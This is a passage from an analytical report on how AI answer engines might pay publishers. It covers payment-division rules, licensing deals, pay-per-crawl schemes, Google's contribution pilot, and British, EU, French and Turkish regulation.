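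Rewarding the first publisher also depends on knowing who was first. Only a third of the premium pages and 58% of the others had an exact publication time. Many had only a date, which the software recorded as midnight, making them look earlier than they were. The ranges in the table come from four ways of handling the missing times. One specialist information site rose from 95th place under equal shares to fourth under first publication, ahead of almost every newsroom. The researchers doubt that it reported those facts first and suspect that its recorded times are wrong.

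All of the premium publishers' gain from the first-publication rule went to American outlets, whose share rose from 20.1% to 28.7%. The share of premium outlets elsewhere fell from 21.8% to 20.9%. This may be because the search service was aimed at Americans, or because foreign outlets had worse records of publication times. The result would still worry a French or Indian newspaper deciding whether to join.

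Eight of the 15 authors work at Microsoft, which runs a marketplace that pays publishers for content in AI answers. A company that already crawls the web could also build the index the authors recommend much more easily than most. They deliberately chose a heavily covered event, so the amount of repetition is probably unusual. They had no hand-checked data on how accurately the software merged blocks. When they added random errors to as many as a fifth of the records, the premium publishers' gain from first publication stayed close to eight points. But real errors might not be random, because the software could be worse at reading some kinds of outlet than others.

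### Who would join

| | Equal shares | First publication | Indispensability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money going to the top 10 publishers | 23.2% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| Money going to the top 50 | 50.1% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Publishers paid nothing | None | 34.6% | 12.3% |

These figures cover the 1,103 publishers in Mobius and colleagues' index that carried at least one cited block. Under first publication, over a third of them would earn nothing and have no reason to take part. If they only copy others, the engine loses little when they leave. But some may have confirmed the news independently, and the index doesn't show which ones did.

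Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that Shapley payments help small sources, because a page that is the only one to answer a rare question gets most of the credit for it. They are right about the page's share, but the amount it receives also depends on how much money there is to divide. If an engine set aside one cent for each of 800 answers about tomatoes and the gardener got half, the gardener would receive $4. Mobius and colleagues don't estimate the total an engine would pay, which most publishers would care about more than the rule for dividing it.

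People also decide whether to join by comparing the payment with their costs. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google Research, study this problem mathematically in *Compensation Design*. In their basic model, a platform divides a fixed budget without knowing creators' costs, and creators join only if their payment at least covers their own costs.

Dividing the budget by Shapley value can leave no stable group of participants. In one example there are four creators, and the third always wants to take part. At the start, only the first and third participate. The second then joins, which reduces the first one's payment below its costs, so the first leaves. The fourth joins, the second leaves, the first comes back and the fourth leaves. Only the first and third are left again, so the cycle can repeat forever.

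The authors propose paying each participant

*B* × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)] / *v*(*S*),

where *B* is the budget and *S* is the set of participants. This pays for what the platform would lose if that creator left. If the value of extra creators declines as more join, there is always at least one stable group. When each creator's costs are small compared with the budget, any stable group also provides at least about half the value of the best one the budget could cover. Without knowing the creators' costs, no fixed rule can guarantee more than half.

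The rule is stable because it drives duplicates out. While the gardener and the magazine both take part, each earns nothing for the trial results. If one leaves, the other gets half the budget, but the rule doesn't ensure that the gardener is the one who stays. Participation is unstable under Shapley payments, but this may not do much harm. The paper shows that if creators learn by trial and error whether to join, the average value over time has nearly the same guarantee.

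### Copies, tricks and false reports

The Shapley value prevents copies from taking money from unrelated pages, but a publisher can still profit by copying its own pages. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proved that adding a copy under a second identity never lowers a participant's total payoff, and can raise it where contributions overlap. Suppose the magazine opens a second website with the same article. Three sites now share the half of the payment assigned to the trial results. The magazine owns two of them, so its share of the total payment rises from a quarter to a third, and the gardener's falls to a sixth.

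Han and colleagues compare this with the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every combination of the other pages instead of every order. The magazine's two sites would earn an eighth each, so the magazine would gain nothing by copying. But the gardener's payment would still fall from a quarter to an eighth, and an eighth of the money would go unspent. If the engine scaled up the payments to use the whole amount, the magazine would get two-sevenths and copying would be profitable again.

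According to Mobius and colleagues, publishers can't gain by copying under their index because it credits each block once, however many articles contain it. This works when a publisher repeats itself on one site. But the index identifies publishers by their web domain, so under the equal-shares rule a publisher with a second domain would earn a second share. The first-publication rule removes that incentive but encourages publishers to publish before checking or to backdate articles. The indispensability rule rewards publishers for wording a common fact so strangely that the software fails to merge it with other versions. Mobius and colleagues treat the indispensability rule as an extreme case and don't recommend it.

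Publishers can also rewrite their pages to get more credit, a behaviour that *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) models. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) proposes rewarding factual content that a source supports and penalising suspected manipulation. In simulations, this led creators to make more substantial improvements to their pages and produced better answers. A real engine would have to tell manipulation from honest editing, which may be harder outside a simulation.

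Ye and Yoganarasimhan worry less about gaming, because AI companies keep the details of their search systems secret. But that secrecy would also prevent the gardener from checking whether a payment was correct. Mobius and colleagues want to let publishers inspect their blocks, the recorded times and the list of others who carried the same fact. This access would make payments easier to trust, but it would probably also help publishers manipulate them.

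None of the three rules for the news index depends on whether a report is true. A false story that nobody else repeats looks exclusive, so its author would get the full payment under equal shares or first publication. Mobius and colleagues reply that invented stories make up a tiny part of the news people consume. But the research they cite dates from 2019 and 2020, before anyone could earn money by supplying invented facts to an answer engine.

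One possible safeguard is to pay more for facts that several sources confirm. Patel and colleagues suggest multiplying the value of a point by 1 + λ(*t* − 1), where *t* is the number of sources that support it and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, a point with a base value of 1 is worth 1.5 when two sources support it, and each source receives 0.75. The extra money buys better evidence if the second source did its own reporting. If it only copied the first, the engine pays 50% more without getting any new evidence, so Patel and colleagues suggest removing duplicates or capping the bonus.

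### Should anyone be paid for facts?

Copyright protects the way an article is written but not the facts it reports. Once a newspaper has published a fact, other publishers are free to report it in their own words, and they constantly do. Very few of the 35 publishers that carried an average cited news block can have discovered it themselves. An AI company might reasonably ask why it should pay for facts that newspapers take from each other for free. This objection is strongest against equal shares, which would give most of the money for a widely reported fact to publishers that repeated it.

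But a fact can be expensive to discover and costs almost nothing to copy. Mobius and colleagues cite research by Cagé and colleagues, who found that much online news is copied and that copies appear almost at once. Publishing first could still bring a newspaper some readers and a reputation for breaking news, but an answer engine can take away much of this benefit by giving people the fact without a visit to the newspaper's site. Paying newspapers for publishing first would replace part of what they lose. Nobody would have to own facts, because an engine could choose to pay for a steady supply of new ones, much as newspapers pay news agencies.

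Voluntary payment is difficult because an engine can get the same fact from many other publishers. If the first publisher asks for money, the engine can use a later article from a site that charges less or nothing. One engine's payments would also help its competitors, since they could use the reporting it paid for.

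## Payment schemes in operation: what publishers have been paid

AI companies pay some publishers, even though they could often get the same facts elsewhere for free. The largest known payments are flat fees, which give an AI company access to a publisher's articles for several years, regardless of how much it uses them. Other schemes charge a crawler's operator each time it fetches a page, or pay a publisher when an answer uses its content.

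These schemes are all hard to evaluate because AI companies choose whom to pay, most contracts are secret, and nobody has compared paid publishers with similar unpaid ones. Many of the published sums come from journalists' unnamed sources. These sums show what a few publishers have received, but not what an ordinary publisher could expect.

### Flat fees for large publishers

In 2024, OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year to train its models on their articles, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026). News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, got a much larger deal, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Since then, the focus of licensing deals has shifted from training models to using articles in AI answers. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*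 (2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 such deals, has seen training become less common in them.

The details in the table come from Press Gazette, Columbia Journalism Review, and Davies's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (2026).

| Publisher and AI company | Reported payment | What the deal covers |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Archive articles, and retrieval of new information |
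| *The New York Times* and Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | Summaries and short extracts in products such as Alexa, and training |
| People Inc and Meta | Flat fee, amount undisclosed | "All-you-can-eat" access for several years |
| *Financial Times* and OpenAI | Undisclosed | Training, and summaries with links in ChatGPT |
| *Le Monde* and Perplexity | Undisclosed | Answers with links, but not training |

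Some publishers also receive software, which makes the deals harder to compare. Gannett, the owner of *USA Today*, got access to Perplexity's models to build its own products. Company accounts are also of limited use for comparing deals. People Inc, which publishes *People* and Investopedia, reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. Apple News is an app for reading articles, so readers can't tell from the total how much Meta paid for AI use.

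A flat fee gives a publisher a predictable income, and neither side has to count how often an answer uses an article. But the fee stays the same whether use grows or falls. The price depends mainly on bargaining power. An interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* says that OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signs a few more. The amateur gardener would be very unlikely to get such a deal, but a magazine that reprinted the tomato trial could sell access to the results as part of its archive.

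Publishers without a deal may have missed their chance. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, reports that a publishing executive said talks with AI companies had all but stopped, and that a consultant who tracks AI in newsrooms considers the market effectively closed. These are two people's impressions, whereas Cloudflare counted more than 50 major agreements in about a year, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Then, in November 2026, Davies reported that Condé Nast had signed with Meta, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, identified the Associated Press as the first news publisher that Anthropic had paid. Both publishers are very well known, so deals may be continuing mainly for publishers like them.

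### Licences and click-through rates

A licence doesn't seem to protect a publisher's traffic for long. According to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), AI users at first clicked through to licensed publishers at a substantially higher rate than to others. By the fourth quarter of 2025 this advantage had nearly vanished, as click-through rates from AI systems fell six-fold. Publishers without deals still had lower rates, but their rates fell by a smaller proportion.

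An invented example shows how all of this can be true at once. If licensed publishers went from 12 clicks per 1,000 appearances to 2, and the others went from 6 to 1.5, the licensed publishers would still be ahead, but their lead would have shrunk from six clicks to half a click.

The comparison can't show how much a licence affects traffic, because AI companies mostly sign famous publishers, whose links people may be more likely to click anyway. Click-through rates also fall when a publisher appears in many more answers, even if just as many people visit its site. The figures in the Brookings commentary come from a report its author co-wrote for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Brookings receives donations from Google and Microsoft.

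Even so, publishers would be unwise to accept a lower fee in the hope that a licence will bring them readers. A licence may not bring them credit either, since the Tow Center found that AI search tools sometimes failed to identify articles from publishers with deals.

### Charging the crawler

A site owner can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but the file can't enforce the request or collect a fee. Cloudflare can do both for its customers, because requests for their pages go through its network. On 1 July 2025 it began a private test of Pay Per Crawl, in which a site owner sets one price per page for the whole site and chooses whether to let each crawler in free, charge it or block it.

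sysdesign-wiki's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025), a summary of the announcement, and Cloudflare's *What is Pay Per Crawl?* describe how a sale works:

1. The crawler's operator creates two linked cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. The crawler signs its requests with the private key, and Cloudflare uses the published key to check the signature. Any program can call itself OpenAI's crawler, but only one that has OpenAI's private key can produce a valid signature.
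2. If the crawler hasn't offered to pay, it receives the price and the code 402, "Payment Required", instead of the page. This code is a relative of the familiar 404 for missing pages, but websites had hardly ever used it.
3. The crawler can leave, or repeat its request with a line that accepts the price. If it accepts, it gets the page. A crawler can also include an offer to pay in its first request.
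4. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025), owners manage their payments through the payment company Stripe and can see how many pages they have delivered.

If the owner has chosen to block the crawler, it gets a refusal instead of a price.

TollBit offered a similar tollgate earlier. Pachal notes that the company told Press Gazette more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its technology. But a site can install it without any crawler ever paying, so this figure doesn't show how many publishers have been paid. Conroy announced Cloudflare's next payment scheme a year later in *Making AI search smarter*. He called Pay Per Crawl "a real start" but did not say how much crawlers had paid.

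The site sets its own price, but it has to compete with companies that sell copies of its pages. Exa, a data broker that crawls the web and sells the text to AI developers, charges $1 for every 1,000 pages. If the gardener charged the same, and an engine fetched the page for each of the 800 answers about tomatoes, the gardener would earn 80 cents. Jonathan Roberts of People Inc complained to Pachal that the brokers "take content from the internet for free and sell it for money". At least one of them, Parallel, says it pays sources.

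A Cloudflare executive acknowledged the problem on The Rebooting Show: "If you don't have scarcity, there's no market." Cloudflare therefore began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites when it introduced the charge. Blocking them takes a lot of work, though. Tens of thousands of different bots try to copy People Inc's sites every day, and the company blocks all but 38 of them. At the *Financial Times*, one trial account tried to open about a million articles in eight hours, using 700,000 internet addresses.

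Publishers also can't easily charge Google, the company that matters most to them. Google uses the same crawler for ordinary search and for AI, so a site that blocked it could vanish from search (The Next Web, 2026). Sites can now opt out of AI Overviews without losing their search ranking, but the setting doesn't let them charge for being included.

Really Simple Licensing aims to spare publishers from negotiating separately with every AI company. Columbia Journalism Review describes it as an attempt at a clearinghouse where publishers can set payment terms and say how they want to be credited. It launched in September 2025, and publishers including BuzzFeed, Vox Media and the owner of *USA Today* have joined. As with TollBit, a long list of publishers isn't evidence that AI companies are paying. The standard also needs something like Cloudflare's blocking to enforce it, because a crawler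 that ignores robots.txt can also ignore payment terms.

### Paying for delivery

Wikipedia can't charge for permission, since its licence already lets anyone reuse its text. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, instead sells a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, supplying articles and updates in a form that software can process easily. Its customers include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Companies can still copy the pages for free, so Wikimedia can charge only for convenience and reliability. The money can help pay for servers, but it doesn't bring in the readers who might have become editors.

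Google also prefers to pay for content it can't crawl. In a policy paper quoted by Press Gazette, it argues that deals for "specialised, non-public" content are the most likely to be sustainable for developers. This makes commercial sense because competitors can read public pages for free, but such deals leave out most of the pages that answer engines use.

Google's payments to news publishers are a partial exception. Erickson, the Google vice-president responsible for government affairs, makes the company's case in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*. Google pays more than 5,500 European publications for showing previews of their articles in Search, including in its AI features. A separate News AI pilot pays over 200 publications worldwide for extra rights, special delivery and trying out new AI features. Google expanded the pilot in October 2026, according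 to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026).

These schemes reach far more publishers than the flat licences do, but Erickson gives no sums. Press Gazette notes that people have compared the News AI pilot to Google News Showcase, an older programme that paid out at least $1 billion and that many in the industry saw as a way to win goodwill. If the pilot has the same purpose, the payments may reflect the value of publishers' cooperation to Google more than what their articles add to its answers.

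### From pages fetched to pages used

By July 2026, Cloudflare had concluded that crawl counts were a poor measure of how much AI answers use a page. It is therefore turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use, starting with two small AI search companies.

One of them, Ceramic.ai, pays publishers when their content appears in its search results. A page can appear there without contributing to the answer, although The Next Web describes the scheme as payment for content that "shapes an AI answer". Ceramic also shows publishers the top queries that led to their content, which page and extract appeared, and the average rank. The other company, You.com, lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content when they need them, which is more like an ordinary sale. Conroy calls all of this an experiment. Each company sets its own payment method, and publishers decide whether to take part. A Cloudflare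 vice-president told Pachal that Cloudflare hopes to let publishers negotiate as well.

Payment for use could exclude most of the pages an engine reads. Pachal cites a study by AirOps, a marketing software company, that covered 548,000 pages and found that ChatGPT cited only about 15% of the pages it retrieved. He argues that the other 85% still have value, because some uncited pages shape the answer and others may be useful for a later question. He thinks whoever builds the index should pay for the whole library, while whoever runs the product that writes the answers should pay only for what it uses.

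The first part of this argument is weaker than the second, because Tian and colleagues found that most uncited pages in their sample lacked the information needed or were unreadable to the software. The second part is a good reason to pay for availability, since a page about a rare tomato disease might go unused for years and then be the only one that can answer a question. But a fee for being in the index would also reward people who fill it with copies, so the index would need a way to exclude duplicates.

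### Google's AI contribution pilot

In October 2024, Google said it would not share advertising revenue with the publishers it cited in AI Overviews (Fortune, 2024). By September 2026, it was testing payments to about 100 publishers through its AI contribution pilot, which covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*.

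Google pays when a page contributes "significantly" to an answer while the AI is generating it. Google's help document, quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI*, excludes pages that only confirm a fact or that Google links to after the answer exists, so Google can cite a page without paying its publisher. In principle, this is close to Wallat and colleagues' distinction between faithful citations and those added afterwards. Google is in a better position than outside researchers to trace what its model used, but it hasn't shown how accurately it does so.

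Participants see a monthly earnings figure in Search Console, Google's website for site owners, with some history but no breakdown of the calculation. Google therefore decides what counts as a contribution, measures it and sets the price, and publishers can only accept the terms or leave. If the gardener joined and earned nothing, they could not find out whether Google had paid the magazine for its reprint instead.

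Schwartz (2026), in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, quotes The Information's figures, which come from people familiar with the pilot:

| Participant | Reported earnings |
|---|---|
| One that joined early | More than $1 million a year |
| One that joined a few months earlier | About $50,000 to $60,000 so far |
| Smaller sites | Less than $1,000 over several months |
| Several small and midsize sites | Less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue |

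At 0.1%, a site with $1 million a year in advertising revenue would receive $1,000 from the pilot. AI Overviews might cost such a site roughly a hundred times that. If half of its visits used to come from Google and it lost the 19% of search clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured, its total visits would fall by nearly a tenth. If advertising revenue fell in line with visits, the site would lose about $95,000 a year. The comparison is rough, because their experiment covered only American desktop users and Google may supply much less than half of a site's visits.

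The payments also change from month to month without explanation. Some subjects reportedly earn more than others. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, mentions anime and gaming, which have keen audiences and less competing coverage. A Shapley-like rule would produce this pattern, but so could a few successful sites on these subjects, and the account is third-hand.

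Google told Davies and Guaglione (2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*) that the pilot is an early attempt to learn how best to reward high-quality content, and that the money comes on top of the traffic and tools it already provides. That is a reasonable defence of small sums in a first test. Critics told the reporters that the pilot looks more like a "legal fig leaf", and one source called it "quite black box". Another participant told The Information that Google seemed to be testing an arrangement where it alone sets the value of the content it uses.

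The pilot could provide much better evidence than it has so far. If more sites apply than Google wants to accept, Google could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, compare the sites it chose with those it didn't. This would show whether the payments lead sites to publish more original work, or at least keep them from blocking Google's AI features.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Perplexity and ProRata

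Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, which launched in February 2026, also pays publishers according to how much AI products use their content. People Inc had agreed to join in November 2025. Microsoft's Copilot assistant was the first buyer, and Press Gazette reports that Microsoft wants to bring in others. With several buyers, a publisher could sell to many AI companies without negotiating a contract with each, and might get a better price than from a single buyer. In October 2026, Pachal still described Microsoft as testing the model.

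Amazon pays *The New York Times* a reported yearly sum, but under its March 2026 deal with Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, payment depends on use. The Reach deal covers Amazon's Nova model and answers from Alexa. Reach's chief executive, Piers North, told staff that this gave the company more control and visibility than a flat fee for universal access. He didn't explain what counts as a use, which matters because payment for each spoken answer would be quite different from payment for each article Amazon retrieves.

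Perplexity shares advertising revenue with publishers in its programme. Gannett joined in July 2025 with content from *USA Today* and more than 200 local news brands, but didn't disclose the terms. A revenue share exposes the publisher to some of the AI company's commercial risk. If Perplexity sells few advertisements beside its answers, a publisher will earn little, even if its percentage is generous and the answers often use its work.

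ProRata goes furthest in linking payment to attribution. Its search engine, Gist.ai, answers only from licensed content, and an algorithm estimates how much each source contributed and divides the money in proportion. More than 500 publications had joined by June 2025, including *The Atlantic* and *The Guardian*. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it treats copies or which of the formal rules for dividing money it most resembles. Even a perfectly fair division could leave each publisher with very little, because Gist.ai has only its own revenue to share.

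### Who gets to see the numbers

The Brookings commentary argues that publishers negotiate without knowing how often AI companies use their content or how much those companies earn from it. It also describes a "double bind" in which AI answers take away traffic and push publishers towards licensing income, while some of the companies behind those answers now run the licensing schemes. Smaller intermediaries such as TollBit and ProRata offer an alternative, but most depend on venture capital, and a large technology company could buy them.

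Participants in Google's pilot see only a total for their earnings. Google could presumably list earnings by page, since it already tells site owners how often each page appears in its AI features. Ceramic, an AI search company, reports queries and extracts to publishers without giving away its ranking method. Platforms do have reasons to keep some things secret, because secrecy makes payments harder to game and a company still testing a payment rule may not want to commit to it, but neither reason explains why Google gives participants only a total.

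The Brookings author also objects to paying only for retrieval, since a model could not write fluent answers without training on publishers' work. An AI company might reply that it retrieves today's news because training can't supply it, and that each use should have its own price. The disagreement affects what a publisher gives up by signing, because a contract covering only answers might still weaken a later claim over training.

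Local newspapers, minority-language outlets and individual writers are almost entirely absent from the licensing market, according to the same commentary. Google's pilot, which has spread well beyond news, does include small sites, but they received the smallest reported payments. Collective deals could lower the cost of signing up each one. In March 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, agreed a deal with the image-generation company Bria that any of its 2,200 members can join. Payments depend on how often Bria's product uses their content. An individual like the gardener would first need an association to join.

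## Regulation, court cases and proposed citation standards

Google decides for itself which publishers to pay and how much. It could do so partly because publishers had no practical way to keep their pages out of its AI answers. On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give them that choice, a requirement the CMA called a world first.

### The bind before the order

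Google uses one crawler for both search and AI, so a site that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews had to leave Google's index or add a "nosnippet" tag. The tag also removed the text preview under the site's link in ordinary results.

Suppose the gardening magazine gets 1,000 visits a month from Google. If AI Overviews reduce that number by 19%, the drop Agarwal and Sen measured across all searches, the magazine still gets 810 visits, compared with none if it leaves Google's index. It therefore stays even if it objects to AI Overviews, and Google doesn't need to offer it anything in return.

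In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a designation for companies with entrenched market power that lets the CMA set rules for their conduct without proving that they broke the law. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) identifies three problems: publishers had too little choice over how Google's AI used their pages, they knew too little about that use, and AI answers didn't credit them effectively. It counts anyone who puts content on the web as a publisher, so an amateur gardener who posts online has the same rights as a national newspaper.

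### What Google must do

| Problem | What the CMA requires | What the CMA decided not to require |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | A way to withhold pages from AI answers and from AI training, with no effect on rank in ordinary results | Separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode, or separate crawlers |
| Transparency | A clear explanation of how Google uses pages, counts of appearances and clicks in AI features, and labels on the visits they send | Separate figures for each AI feature, or measures of factual accuracy |
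| Attribution | Reasonable steps to credit pages clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach them | A minimum standard of prominence, or a special complaints procedure |

Google must let publishers withhold single pages or whole sections of a site from AI answers in Search. A magazine, for example, could withhold its round-up of tomato trials but leave its recipes in. Google argued that this would require crawling pages repeatedly and would confuse users. The CMA replied that it had seen no evidence of extra crawling, and that Google already offered page-level settings for other purposes.

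Google is not allowed to get around a refusal by paying another company to crawl the site, or to punish the site by lowering its rank in other countries. But it may still use datasets open to everyone, although publishers told the CMA that the legality of some is disputed. It also doesn't have to remove anything its models have already learned.

Many publishers wanted Google to use a separate AI crawler that they could block themselves. So did Cloudflare, which sells crawler blocking. The CMA thought this would work about as well as the opt-out but cost much more. It also pointed out that, even with a second crawler, somebody would still have to check what Google did with the pages it had fetched for search.

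The labels on visits may be one of the most useful parts of the order. A publisher will be able to see which visitors came from an AI answer, then use its own records to find out how long those visitors stayed and whether they subscribed. This would help test Google's claim that clicks from AI features are worth more, which Agarwal and Sen could only partly examine. The CMA preferred labels to a quality score calculated by Google because publishers would trust their own figures more.

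Most of the order took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the decision. Google has until 3 March 2027 to provide the page-level controls. It must report to the CMA every six months for the first year, then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. Google made some changes early, offering the opt-out for whole sites worldwide by the end of August and adding click counts to its reports two days before the deadline.

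The order covers AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Its rules on credit and click data apply only to AI features in Search. Publishers can withhold pages from the separate Gemini assistant, but Google has no duty under this order to credit them there. This gap is significant because Gemini credited sources poorly in the EBU and BBC's tests. The order does not cover ChatGPT or Perplexity.

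### Would more citations mean fewer clicks?

The CMA's draft guidance would have required Google to consider which pages made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that this is inherently difficult to determine, and that its answers might show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources as a result. It predicted that answers would get worse, users would trust them less, and publishers might get fewer clicks. It also argued that no rule was needed because it already had good reasons to cite its sources and the opt-out would give it another.

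The CMA gave way on the details. It dropped "significant contribution", which it considered ambiguous and technically hard to apply, and declined to prescribe a design because people can reasonably disagree about which is best. It kept the general duty so that publishers can be confident of getting credit when Google uses their pages, and readers can reach those pages. The final wording also lets Google consider users' experience, "design aesthetics and source diversity".

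The CMA didn't test Google's prediction about clicks, and there is little evidence either way. He and Liu's experiments varied how much detail people saw about each source, not how many sources an answer cited. Google could easily test the prediction by showing randomly chosen users different numbers of links.

Google's point that it is hard to tell which page shaped an answer has better support, since laboratory tests often give conflicting results. Yet payments in Google's own pilot depend on whether a page contributed "significantly" to an answer. Mistakes matter less in a small pilot than under a legal duty, but Google evidently has some way of estimating a page's contribution.

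Dropping the test also leaves the purpose of a citation unclear. The CMA wants citations to let readers check an answer and to help publishers maintain the value of their brands. Readers can check a sentence against any page that supports it, but crediting the right publisher requires a link to the page Google actually used. A duty to attribute "accurately" could require either kind of link.

### Choice without payment

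The order doesn't require Google to pay anyone, although several respondents had asked for such a requirement or for faster work on fair terms. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' bargaining position and will watch whether Google signs more deals with them. If necessary, it will consider further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value".

Davies and Cohen, two academic researchers whose submission the CMA cites, doubted that an opt-out would work and proposed compulsory licensing instead. They argued that Google's greater bargaining power undermined press publishers' right, under the EU's copyright directive, to refuse the use of their content or demand a fee.

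Their doubts seem well founded for most news. Threatening to leave gives a publisher bargaining power only if Google needs its pages. Mobius and colleagues found that dozens of publishers carried the average cited news fact, so losing one would hardly affect Google. Losing all of them would, but competition law generally prevents rivals from organising a boycott. A site with information nobody else has is in a stronger position, but only until someone copies it. If the gardener opted out, Google could still get the trial results from the magazine.

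So far, as Liu found, almost nobody has left, perhaps because leaving doesn't bring back the lost clicks.

### The European Commission's investigation

In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. According to Duchêne (2026) in *Google AI summaries*, the Commission is examining whether Google broke competition rules by using this content to train and provide AI services without appropriate payment. The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of the company's global annual revenue or order it to change its practices.

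The opt-out has become central to this case too. In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about it, with replies due by 28 August. According to *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the Commission asked whether they would use the opt-out, what would influence their decision, and about Google's plan to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single AI Search. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, explains that a publisher might refuse because opting out would protect its content from the summaries but could remove it from the part of the page that people see first.

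If few publishers use the opt-out, Google could take it as a sign that they like being in AI answers, while publishers could reply that they would lose too much by leaving. To decide between these explanations, the Commission would need to know what a site loses by leaving, perhaps from a trial that withdrew randomly chosen pages from AI answers.

On 29 October, five French publishing and marketing groups announced a complaint to the European Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that the groups haven't published the complaint and that their statement contains no traffic figures. The Commission's investigation was still open then. That investigation is separate from the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (European Commission, 2026), which found that Google ranked its own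 shopping, flight, train and hotel services too favourably in search results.

### France's dispute over payment

French publishers have a stronger legal claim to payment than British ones. A 2019 French law gives newspapers, magazines and news agencies a "neighbouring right", related to copyright, to charge online services for using their content. On 21 June 2022, the French competition authority made Google's promises about negotiating these payments legally binding (Autorité de la concurrence, *Droits voisins*, 2022). In 2024 it fined Google €250 million for breaking some of them.

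Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July 2026. GESTE's *Google AI Overviews AI Mode* (2026), a statement by three French industry groups, suggests the 2022 promises probably delayed the launch by several months. On 11 August the Alliance de la presse d'information générale, which represents nearly 300 newspapers, complained to the competition authority.

The Alliance accuses Google of launching the features before negotiating in good faith. It complains in its statement (English text in CEPIC's *Google's AI services*, 2026) that Google offered publishers only an update to their existing licence or a technical withdrawal that would make them less visible. Google replied that it had revised its payments to account for protected content in its AI features, and that publishers could choose whether to appear. The dispute therefore concerns both whether Google pays and whether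 it negotiated the payments fairly.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* that the Alliance wants the authority to act as it did in July, when it ordered Meta to return to negotiations and draw up a payment plan. The authority's president, Benoît Cœuré, said at the time that publishers should be paid for protected content used in AI Overviews. His remark is encouraging for the Alliance, but it isn't a ruling on its complaint.

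The Alliance also cites an estimate by Arcom, the French media regulator, that appears in English in two versions. According to Duchêne's article, AI summaries cause a traffic loss of 33% to 38%, but according to CEPIC's translation, they account for 33% to 38% of the traffic loss. Under the second version, if a site had lost 30% of its visits, AI summaries would be responsible for about ten percentage points of that loss. The estimate can't be compared with the measured losses without its original method and definition.

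France has since gone further than Britain on payment. Boero (2026) reports in *Droits voisins* that on 19 November the French parliament adopted a law that will let Arcom demand data from platforms, impose penalties and set the payment. Publishers now negotiate without this data, so it could matter to them as much as the price.

But the French right belongs to the press, so the gardener has no claim under it. The EU directive behind it also excludes links, very short extracts and mere facts from the right, so an AI answer that restates an article's facts in new words may not be covered. A regulator with the power to set a price would still have to decide what Google must pay for.

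Turkey combined the British and French approaches in an interim order of 8 October. Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, reports that Turkish news sites can leave Google's AI answers without leaving search, and that Google must offer them non-discriminatory terms that reflect the value of their content.

### Copying, competition and false credit in court

Publishers have also sued AI companies over retrieved content. In the main cases, they claim that a company copied articles without permission, abused its market power to get them, or put a publisher's name on text the publisher never wrote.

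| Case | Kind of complaint | Rulings by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Penske v. Google, Washington | Competition | None on the claims themselves |
| Dow Jones and the *New York Post* v. Perplexity, New York | Copying and false credit | The judge refused to dismiss the case or move it to California |
| Advance v. Cohere, New York | Copying and false credit | The judge let the disputed claims proceed |
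| Like Company v. Google, Hungary | Copying | None; the Hungarian court sent questions to the EU's Court of Justice |

Penske, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in September 2025, alleging that it used its search monopoly to make publishers supply content for AI answers as a condition of appearing in the ordinary results. The CMA set out to remove the same condition. The worldwide opt-out may weaken Penske's case for the period since August 2026, but it doesn't undo any earlier harm.

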